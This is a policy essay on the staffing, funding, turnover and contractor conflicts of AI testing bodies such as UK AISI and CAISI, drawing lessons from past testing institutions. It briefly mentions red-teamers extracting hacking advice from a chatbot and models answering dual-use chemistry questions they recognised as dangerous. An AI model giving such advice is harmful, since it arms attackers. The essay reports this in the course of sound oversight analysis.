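Written instructions preserve only part of a test method. In a test of a battery additive, for example, the treated and untreated batteries should start in the same condition. This is rarely possible, according to NIST's history of the Bureau, so testers need many batteries and some statistics. The result also depends on how fast the batteries discharge. People who have run such a test for years know which details affect the result, but they seldom write them all down. AI evaluators develop similar knowledge about prompts, tools and computing budgets.

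Experience matters most when a result looks odd. Laboratory staff caught one of Bolar's swapped drugs because they noticed that the tablets looked like the original brand, which no protocol required them to check. When an AI model fails a task, someone likewise has to read the transcript and decide whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or was given a broken task.

A testing body's standing with developers also depends partly on the individuals who work there. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards. He told The New York Times in May 2026 that developers try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Developers' engineers have good reason to listen to people who can do that, and a replacement would have to earn the same attention.

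The NBS section that tested batteries kept this kind of knowledge for half a century. George Vinal joined the Bureau in 1908 and led the section from its formation in 1918 until he retired in 1950. His successor, Walter Hamer, had worked at the Bureau for fifteen years and stayed until 1970. The section also did research, and at the military's request it set up a small plant to make experimental battery plates. Vinal wrote the standard textbook, *Storage Batteries*, which went through four editions. When the maker of AD-X2 challenged the Bureau, the section's staff could draw on thirty years of tests of battery additives, nearly all done under Vinal.

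Such long service had a drawback. After three decades of dealing with useless additives, Vinal saw little point in testing another. A newer chief might have been less sure that a test was pointless. The arrangement also depended heavily on two people, and the Bureau disbanded the section when Hamer retired.

Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of lead-acid batteries. An expert in questioning models through a chat window, as UK AISI did in 2023, would be of little use now. A new hire from an AI developer may know more about current models than a colleague who has spent three years in government. But the institute also needs someone to keep old and new tests comparable, or it could not measure how fast an ability is growing.

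### Budgets, pay and vacancies

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million (mid-2026) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (November 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (mid-2026) |
| Top ordinary salary | £145,000, about $195,000 (May 2026) | $195,200 (2025) |
| Recruitment | Eight listings (October 2026) | No team hiring (September 2026) |
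| Leadership | Two directors (November 2026) | An acting director who also runs NIST (November 2026) |

ABC News put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's allocation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, because it also counts $10 million that CAISI borrowed over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. In addition to its £66 million, the UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

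CAISI's allocation pays for few staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that a technical employee on the top ordinary federal salary costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. A staff that small is consistent with Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI.

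The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. That figure includes lawyers, economists and policy staff, so it is not comparable with UK AISI's count of technical staff.

The British and American salary limits are almost identical. The British limit does not apply to senior leaders, and NIST has special powers to exceed the American one for some senior scientists. Both limits are far below what developers pay. The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and an offer of $2 million a year would be about ten times either limit.

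CAISI has obstacles to recruitment besides pay. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams at the end of September 2026, from cybersecurity to chemistry and biology, and none of them was hiring. The centre also requires American citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers who live in the United States. Britain does not require citizenship for every post; Davies, for example, is not a British citizen. UK AISI describes itself as "scaling quickly", but its job board in October suggested a slower pace. At least four of the eight listings, including the one for research director, only invited expressions of interest.

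Both bodies have changed leaders repeatedly. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The two people chosen to lead it in April 2026 were both gone by the end of July. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the lack of permanent leadership. In Britain, Jade Leung stepped back as UK AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by October. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in the spring, was no longer in charge by the end of November, when two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister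 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The British institute has filled its top post, but it has changed nearly as many senior staff as the American one.

American politicians of both parties want to spend more on CAISI. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The White House requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

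IFP's own estimate is $84 million. IFP assumes that the tests would run for many years without major changes, so most of the engineers CAISI needs to build them could later move to other work. UK AISI's experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner. In about a year, AI models went from solving none of its expert hacking tasks to solving most of them. Once the best models nearly always pass a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, so testers have to keep building harder ones.

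### How turnover adds up

Suppose a quarter of a team leaves every year and everyone is equally likely to go. After three years, 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42 percent, of the original members remain. If only a tenth leave each year, 73 percent remain. A team of twenty would have about eight experienced people left in the first case and about fifteen in the second.

The figures are worse for a test that only one person knows how to run. At 25 percent annual turnover, the chance that this person is still there after three years is 42 percent. If two people know the test, the chance that at least one remains is about 67 percent, and with three people it is about 80 percent. Training a second and a third person therefore reduces this risk for little effort, though a small body may have nobody to spare. The figures for two and three people assume that people leave independently, but close colleagues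 often leave together.

A government technical body could plausibly lose a quarter of its staff in one year. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people, or 24 percent of its staff, in a year, leaving 289. NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 posts since January 2025, partly through voluntary departures that the administration encouraged.

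A NIST programme checks the encryption in products that the American and Canadian governments buy. Outside laboratories test each product, and NIST's staff then review hundreds of pages of documents. The last thirty reviews took an average of 348 days. The backlog had still fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, partly because the staff had automated some of the work. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed. Automation can make up for some departures when the work is routine, as much of this was, but it helps less with an unfamiliar AI model that behaves strangely.

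### Paying more

In 2016 Congress allowed the FDA to pay scientific and technical staff outside the normal federal scale, up to the president's salary of $400,000. This helped the agency compete for specialists, but it still had staff shortages. The GAO reported in November 2024 that the vacancy rate among the FDA's drug inspectors had risen from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024. Inspectors left because of heavy travel and workloads as well as pay. Inspections in fiscal year 2023 were 36 percent below the pre-pandemic level. Good salaries did not make FDA jobs secure either, and in 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs.

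The Securities and Exchange Commission had more success. The GAO found that about a third of the commission's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, many of them for better-paid private work. In 2002 Congress let the commission match the pay of American banking regulators, and turnover fell. Higher pay was probably only part of the reason, because the stock market had also slumped by then, which made jobs on Wall Street scarcer. The commission also had a smaller pay gap to close than AI testers face, and while a government might double a salary, it will not raise it tenfold.

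Slow hiring loses candidates whom better pay might have attracted. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) argued for the AI Talent Act bill on the ground that companies "can hire faster and pay more". Congress can let an agency hire without the usual procedure for advertising posts and ranking applicants, a power known in the US as direct hire. Moore's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would write this power into permanent law for the military's test ranges and for DOT&E. The science committee's bill on CAISI had a clause letting the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 people, presumably by a similar shortcut. Obernolte's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) proposed deleting that limit.

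In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the posts in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the year before. UK AISI has done much better in filling its technical posts. It pays salaries that are high for the civil service but low compared with its competitors'. Its staff also get access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and work that they consider important.

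### Borrowed staff and fixed terms

American agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The employee keeps their job at a university, local government or eligible non-profit organisation and works for the agency for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. The Act does not let agencies borrow people from companies, so CAISI could bring in a professor this way but not an OpenAI engineer. Borrowed staff can be expensive, because the agency often matches the pay at their home institution. The National Science Foundation's inspector general calculated that 184 borrowed scientists cost the foundation an average of $36,000 more each in 2012 than permanent staff would have.

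CAISI also accepts guest researchers and works with non-profit groups, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. IFP proposes adding a NIST foundation, which could fund fellowships with money from philanthropists and industry. That would widen the choice of recruits, but a developer could then help pay the people who test its models. The foundation would need a rule against this, or at least a common fund whose donors could not choose the fellows.

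Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some of UK AISI's staff describe their jobs the same way. The best-known model is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, where programme managers usually stay for three to five years. People who know they can leave are more willing to accept a lower salary for a while, and regular departures make room for new ideas. But DARPA pays others to do research, runs no laboratories of its own and does not have to repeat the same measurement ten years later.

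Fixed terms also remove experienced people faster than ordinary turnover does. If everyone serves exactly four years and starting dates are evenly spread, a quarter of the team leaves each year, and after three years only a quarter of the original team remains. With random departures at the same yearly rate, 42 percent would remain, because some people would stay for a decade. However, fixed terms make leaving dates known in advance, so the body can appoint successors early and have them work alongside the people they are replacing for some months. A sensible compromise would be a small permanent group that maintains the tests, with other specialists coming for a few years at a time.

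### Research freedom and national laboratories

Many good scientists will accept a lower salary if they can do and publish their own research. Research also makes them better testers. Bernice Eddy, who had warned about Cutter's vaccine, found a few years later that extracts of the monkey kidney cells used to make polio vaccine caused tumours in hamsters. Testers had not checked vaccine batches for this. Other scientists soon identified the cause as a monkey virus, SV40, that had contaminated the vaccine. Eddy's superiors at the National Institutes of Health had dismissed her finding. After she described it at a meeting in 1960, they restricted her public talks, and she later lost her laboratory.

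UK AISI lets its researchers publish their work. Its staff published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, according to the institute's website. CAISI could offer candidates a similar opportunity until its public reports were paused in June 2026. The pause probably made recruitment harder, because researchers who cannot publish for two years will find it harder to get a good academic job afterwards, but nobody has measured the effect.

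The government owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but contractors run them and employ the staff, so civil service rules do not apply and pay does not have to follow the federal scale. In 2005 the GAO judged that the contractors' methods of recruiting and keeping people with critical skills were generally effective. The laboratories also prepared for the retirement of designers who had seen their bombs tested, because the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and new designers could not gain that experience. Los Alamos had its experienced designers teach a long formal course to their successors.

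These laboratories have another advantage, because no private company competes for bomb designers, though computer scientists there do get offers from technology companies. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories. Moving the centre would not in itself change its staff's pay, since the department's own employees are civil servants too. For pay to change, the laboratories would have to employ the testers.

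### Hiring from the developers

The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI before she joined UK AISI, and Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. This background is useful because developers do not tell UK AISI how they train their leading models. Even without revealing a company's secrets, a former employee knows which questions to ask and which answers are implausible.

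Hiring from AI companies also raises serious doubts about testers' impartiality. A former employee may own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to go back. Someone from OpenAI may have to judge Anthropic's models and could be biased against a competitor. A grudge against a former employer would distort results just as much. UK AISI's record offers some reassurance, since The New York Times reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including those of companies where the institute's leaders used to work. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they may not be able to tell if a tester was lenient by not looking very hard for problems.

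Rules on shareholdings deal with the most obvious conflict of interest. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances. There is an exception for small holdings in listed companies, generally up to $15,000. Employees can often sell their shares and postpone the tax. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell, because the company may have to approve the buyer.

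Staff who sell their shares in an AI developer can miss out on large gains. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion. A stake worth $10,000 at the first valuation would have been worth about $2.25 million at the second, before allowing for new shares issued since. Hogarth could afford to sell, though he said it "wasn't a trivial decision". A young engineer whose savings are mostly in a developer's shares might refuse the job instead. A rule on shares also doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships or hopes of a future job.

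Federal employees should also normally stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, though their agency can make exceptions. This is easy to follow in a large department that deals with thousands of companies. The rule is harder to follow at CAISI, where a team may have a few specialists and a handful of frontier developers to test, and reports often compare several developers' models in one table. A former OpenAI engineer who avoided OpenAI's models would have to miss most of that work.

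Cooling-off rules restrict what American officials may do after they leave government. They may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year, but this rule would not apply to most of CAISI's technical staff. Neither rule stops a tester from joining a developer the following week and working on its models. The public could benefit if the tester repairs the safeguards he or she used to break, but the tester would also bring detailed knowledge of the government's secret tests. A confidentiality agreement prevents the tester from handing over the questions, but the tester would still know what kinds of behaviour the government tests for.

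Britain requires senior officials to ask permission before they take certain outside jobs in the two years after they leave, but the penalties for ignoring the rules have been weak. Conflicts can also arise when someone holds a public post and a company job at the same time. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from particular decisions. ARIA does not test models, but the same question would arise if a member of UK AISI's board took such a job.

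A strict ban on former staff joining developers would protect the tests but discourage recruits. Someone who gives up $1 million a year to spend two years in government loses $2 million, and a one-year ban afterwards would raise the loss to $3 million. A shorter ban, with full pay while it lasts, would be easier to accept. If ten people a year left CAISI and each received six months' salary at the top ordinary rate, the cost would be just under $1 million. That is a tenth of the centre's current allocation, but about 1 percent of the budget that Obernolte thinks it needs.

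## Reliance on contractors

A testing body that cannot hire enough specialists can buy some of their work. Contractors can write test tasks, build software, run the tests and analyse the data. But the body should choose what to test, judge what the results mean and own the data. A contractor that chooses the tests can pick ones its other clients will pass. If it also judges the results, the government is only endorsing a private opinion. Without the data, the government cannot check that opinion or reuse the results once the contract ends.

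In practice, contractors make some of the judgements as well as doing the work. A contractor that builds a simulated company network for a hacking test also decides how well to defend it, and so how hard the test will be. The government therefore needs staff who understand a contractor's work well enough to reject it. After the Dual_EC affair, NIST's advisers told it to hire more cryptographers for the same reason.

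### The Pentagon's testers and their contractors

The law protects DOT&E's right to report to Congress, but the office has bought most of its expertise from contractors since the 1980s. GAO (1990) found that about 90 percent of the office's budget for fiscal years 1987 to 1989, or $31.2 million, had gone to contractors. Private companies received $18.5 million of this. In 1989 a Senate subcommittee reported that some of these companies were assessing tests of weapons they had helped to develop.

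Congress banned this the same year, in a rule that is now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. DOT&E may not hire anyone to advise on the testing of a weapon if they took part in developing, producing or testing it for the armed forces or for another defence contractor. The director can waive the ban by explaining in writing how the office has ensured the adviser's impartiality, and the Pentagon's inspector general must review every waiver.

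The law is stricter about who sets the criteria for a test. A company that helped develop or make the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or assessing performance, and the director cannot waive this rule. The law exempts only companies whose sole role in the project was testing for the government. It also bars the manufacturer's employees from operational tests of major weapons, except in jobs they would do in combat. A realistic test should include the manufacturer's technicians if they will repair the weapon at the front.

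In March 1990 DOT&E went further and stopped using private companies. It relied instead on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit organisation founded in 1956 that did not work for companies or for the armed services. IDA runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The government sets up FFRDCs to meet long-term needs that its own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. An FFRDC has a lasting relationship with its government sponsor and access to sensitive information. In return it must avoid conflicts of interest and keep the sponsor informed of its affairs.

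GAO agreed that IDA was less likely than a company to have a conflict of interest, but it still found some conflicts there. One IDA consultant had worked for a private company on the case for a new Army helicopter before working on its testing. IDA itself had compared candidate aircraft for the Pentagon's buyers and was due to review the tests of the helicopter they chose. GAO had no evidence of biased advice, but it objected that IDA had not told DOT&E about these overlaps. IDA then promised that its testing division would stop working on the same weapons for most other sponsors. An FFRDC such as IDA has no product to sell, but it may be reluctant to find fault with something it once recommended.

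### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the work of all contract staff within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but the deputy secretary, a political appointee, would review each request and so could influence which outside experts the testers used.

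Until then, the office had been allowed 126 civilians and employed 106, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also had between 100 and 200 contract staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) lists IDA, the non-profit MITRE and the defence company CACI among the office's main contractors. Within two weeks, IDA's president told his staff that the Pentagon had cancelled all their tasks for DOT&E and that the institute could not keep its current number of employees, CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported.

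Some of the posts were restored within months. The table, based on GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows authorised civilian posts in the whole office and in its main technical units.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
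| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Hegseth promised in his memo to save more than $300 million a year, about 80 percent of what the office cost. Little of that could have come from civilian salaries. Even at $350,000 a post, IFP's estimate for a technical employee at CAISI, the 96 posts would have cost about $34 million. If the rest came from 200 contract staff, each would have cost more than $1.3 million a year. So either the contracts paid for much more than people's time, or the savings estimate was too high. In an August 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the two armed services committees asked Hegseth who had calculated the estimate.

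The memo gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon added that the change would return DOT&E to the oversight role Congress intended and show more trust in the armed services. In November 2025 Hegseth said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning it would accept more risk of buying faulty weapons so that troops would not have to fight without the weapons they needed.

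Some former officials saw merit in the Pentagon's case for cutting its testing-oversight office. Frank Kendall, air force secretary under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's work had expanded over the years and was burdensome, and that scaling it back might make sense. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run most of the tests themselves.

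William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under Biden, disagreed, arguing that somebody independent has to say whether a weapon was tested properly because its builders and programme managers may not. His objection also applies to Hegseth's argument about risk, because a defence secretary who chooses to accept more risk of buying faulty weapons needs to know how large that risk is. DOT&E's reports are one of the few independent ways to find out.

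### What the auditors found

GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The staff cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes left the list when their tests were complete, when the Pentagon cancelled or merged them, or when DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. But posts fell faster than programmes. The office had about two programmes for each civilian post in 2024 and almost four by January 2026.

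The action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office also lost its senior deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Action officers took over the deputies' duties on top of their own, and a junior official will find it harder to tell a general that his test plan is inadequate.

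Many new weapons were not on the list. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for developing weapons. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

IDA also held the office's raw test data. When the Pentagon stopped IDA's contract, the action officers lost access for about two months while they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository instead of relying on IDA's. That would be expensive, and IDA knows the data well. A cheaper protection would be a contract that requires IDA to give the government an up-to-date copy of the data and keep access open during a handover.

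GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. This is unsurprising after one year, since weapons take many years to develop and a smaller office is less likely to discover such a fault. Congress had ordered DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May. By the end of July, its unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office's duties, including its contracts with FFRDCs, but lets the secretary propose how much is enough.

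### Industrial Bio-Test

DOT&E lost access to good data, but American drug and pesticide regulators had a worse problem in the 1970s. They relied on data that a private laboratory near Chicago, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), had partly invented. IBT carried out more than a third of the country's toxicology tests. Companies paid it to test their products on rats and other animals, sometimes for two years, and then sent its reports to the FDA and the EPA as evidence that the products were safe.

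Conditions in some of IBT's animal rooms made reliable results impossible. Wild rats got in, chewed the feet of caged rats and bred with escaped ones, until technicians could not tell which animals belonged to a study. Some dead rats rotted in their cages until no tissue was left to examine. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it, and a manager made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. The final reports looked like careful science and gave no sign of these problems.

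IBT's largest customer, Monsanto, had some influence over the content of the reports. In 1970 a Monsanto chemist moved to IBT to run the laboratory that was testing Monsanto's PCBs, chemicals used in paints and electrical equipment. He returned to Monsanto two years later. In 1975 a draft report described one of the PCBs as "slightly tumorigenic". IBT changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" at a Monsanto manager's request.

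The FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies in 1976 and began to investigate the others. In 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of fraud, including the chemist from Monsanto. Because so many companies had used IBT, the problem affected many products. In 1982 a trade union federation and an environmental group said that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT's studies were still in use. EPA (1983) acknowledged that many products needed lengthy retesting.

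The FDA proposed rules for "good laboratory practice" in 1976, and they took effect in June 1979, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. The EPA adopted similar rules in 1983. A laboratory must write down its plan and procedures and follow them, confirm the identity and purity of the substance it tests, and keep the raw data so that a regulator can audit them and reach its own conclusions. Quality assurance staff and government inspectors check that it complies. Under these rules, a laboratory that invents a body weight must also invent the record behind it, which makes fraud harder but still possible. In 1991 the EPA began to investigate Craven Laboratories in Texas for falsifying pesticide data, and criminal charges followed.

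A laboratory can also keep perfect records of a bad experiment, such as a test on animals that are insensitive to the chemical being tested. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) accept that the rules were a sensible way to reduce fraud in contract laboratories, but object to treating compliance as a sign of scientific quality. Their example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. American and European regulators gave special weight to two industry-funded studies that followed the rules, and gave much less weight to the many independently replicated, government-funded studies that did not.

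*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defends the regulators by arguing that many laboratories around the world have validated the standard methods, so the methods' strengths and weaknesses are well known. This defence is reasonable for toxicology, but it would not work for AI yet, because few AI tests have gone through similar validation.

The rules on records would transfer more easily. A government could require a contractor to write its test plan in advance, record the exact model version and settings, and hand over every transcript. Officials could then check a random sample. If the contractor had invented or wrongly scored 5 percent of the transcripts, a sample of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92). The government would still need skilled staff to recognise the problem.

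### Accredited laboratories for encryption

In NIST's programme for checking encryption products, the manufacturer hires a private laboratory that the government has accredited. The laboratory tests the product against requirements drawn from a federal standard and sends its results to NIST with a signed letter recommending approval. NIST charges a fee, makes a quick check and assigns reviewers, who can ask for more documents or tests. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes a final joint check before the product receives its certificate.

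The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, just as AI developers now choose and pay their auditors. But the government sets the standard, reads the laboratory's evidence and makes the decision. If a laboratory is too lenient, NIST may send its work back, and the laboratory could eventually lose its accreditation. AI auditors do not yet face a comparable check.

Keeping the final judgement in government has made the system slow. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* recorded average waits of up to 728 days for products under the newest standard. NIST responded by issuing interim certificates after a lighter review. These certificates last two years instead of five. atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of CMVP* objects that they give buyers less assurance. Lawlor (2025) says they also did little to shorten the waits, and estimated that the programme had only about 15 reviewers.

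The queue has since shortened, from 236 products in September 2025 to 182 on 24 November 2026. One of the 182 had been waiting for a reviewer since August 2025. Laboratories accounted for some of the delay. NIST's *Modules In Process List* names 174 of the 182 products, and 65 of those were waiting for the laboratory to answer questions or resubmit documents. The software company SafeLogic submitted a product on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, its laboratory had answered the reviewers' comments and was waiting for their reply.

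NIST (2025) called the process "heavily manual" and too slow to keep up with the industry. In 2026, NIST has been adding software that checks whether submissions to the programme are complete and consistent.

A frontier model could be obsolete before a review like this ended. Z.ai, for example, replaced GLM-5.2 after about two months. Paying for more private tests would not help by itself, because each test would give government reviewers more to read. A government could review a few results thoroughly and check the rest quickly, but it would then have to tell the public which kind of review each model received. Automation would probably help less than it does in testing encryption products, which must produce one correct output for each standard input.

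### Who works for the AI testing bodies

The companies and non-profits that help governments test AI often work for developers too, because both need the same rare skills.

| Government body | Outside organisation | Work for the government | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | SpecterOps | Helped to build simulated networks for hacking tests | Sells security services to companies of all kinds |
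| UK AISI | Irregular | Joint study of token budgets in hacking tests | Tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK AISI | Gray Swan | Ran a public contest in 2025 to attack AI agents | Tests models for developers, several of which sponsored the contest |
| UK AISI | Faculty | Tested models | Has resold OpenAI's models |
| European AI Office | Winners of a 2025 tender | Tests and technical advice | Many likely bidders have worked for developers |
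| CAISI | Scale AI | Chemistry benchmark | Sells training data to developers, and Meta owns 49 percent of it |

Irregular's ties leave more room for bias than SpecterOps's. SpecterOps helped to build the network, but UK AISI ran the tests, counted the steps and published the results. A mistake in the network would affect every model in much the same way, so it would be hard to use one to favour a client. Irregular helped to run and interpret tests of models made by its own customers. But the main finding of that study, that tests with small token budgets understate what models can do, was not flattering to developers.

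A contractor can also develop a conflict of interest after it has done the work. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, and in September Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. A government that checked Faculty's interests only when it signed a contract would have missed this. IDA made the same mistake in the 1980s, when it asked consultants about their other work before hiring them but not afterwards.

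The European AI Office has legal powers to demand access to models, but may need outside help to use those powers. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance. The work covered chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation and wider risks to society, as well as software for testing AI agents. EU procurement rules let the Commission reject a bidder whose other interests could affect the work. If the Commission applied these rules strictly, it would have few bidders left. For example, the non-profits FAR.AI and SecureBio have experience in this field, but both have tested models for OpenAI.

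CAISI's partnership with Scale AI has the most serious conflict of interest. In October 2026 they released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

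CAISI kept some of the important decisions. It chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Scale is not strictly a contractor, because it works under a cooperative research agreement, which lets an American agency contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. That saves public money, but Scale has to earn its return elsewhere, for instance by selling similar tests to other customers.

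Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025. Four months later Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. Scale now helps write a government test for models that compete with those of Meta, its largest shareholder. It could also in principle sell a developer training data that resembles the test questions. There is no sign that Scale has acted dishonestly in either respect, and Fenkell said that it had kept the questions away from the models. But users of the benchmark have to take the company's word for this unless CAISI writes some questions that Scale never sees and compares models' scores on the two sets.

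The Pentagon's rule on contractors would probably bar Scale from this work, since a company that supplies a model's training data has taken part in developing it. Without exceptions, the rule would also exclude most of the other organisations in the table. The waiver might be more useful than the ban. CAISI or UK AISI could publish an explanation each time it used a contractor with ties to a developer, and an inspector general or parliamentary committee could review it. A contractor could also stay out of tests of its own clients' models, although it might still be too harsh on those clients' competitors. The ban on helping to set the criteria, which has no waiver, is worth copying unchanged. Under that ban, Scale could write questions, but CAISI would decide which to use and what counts as a dangerous answer.

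### FFRDCs as assessors of AI

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors to check the NSA's judgements about which models cross the hacking threshold. This would also avoid using contractors that depend on developers. The federation names centres run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

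FFRDCs have several advantages for this work. Their agreements restrict what they can do for other clients, so they do not need developers' money. They already have secure buildings, cybersecurity experience and staff with security clearances. Like the nuclear weapons laboratories, they can pay more than the civil service, though not as much as a developer. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

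Some federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) also have ties to AI developers. In 2024, Carnegie Mellon's centre and OpenAI jointly published advice on testing models' hacking skills. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is also an FFRDC, and it agreed that year to study with OpenAI how the company's models could help people in biology laboratories. Such projects give a centre access and experience, and they are a much weaker tie than a large contract. But a centre that wants the next project has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. GAO's 1990 advice that a centre should disclose every overlap and let the sponsor decide whether it matters would suit this situation.

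A centre's dependence on its sponsor is a greater problem. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under this proposal the department would choose and pay the organisations that check one of its own agencies. The NSA itself sponsors the IDA centre that the federation names. In the 2025 cuts, the Pentagon cancelled IDA's tasks within days, despite IDA's long relationship with DOT&E and its independence from weapons makers.

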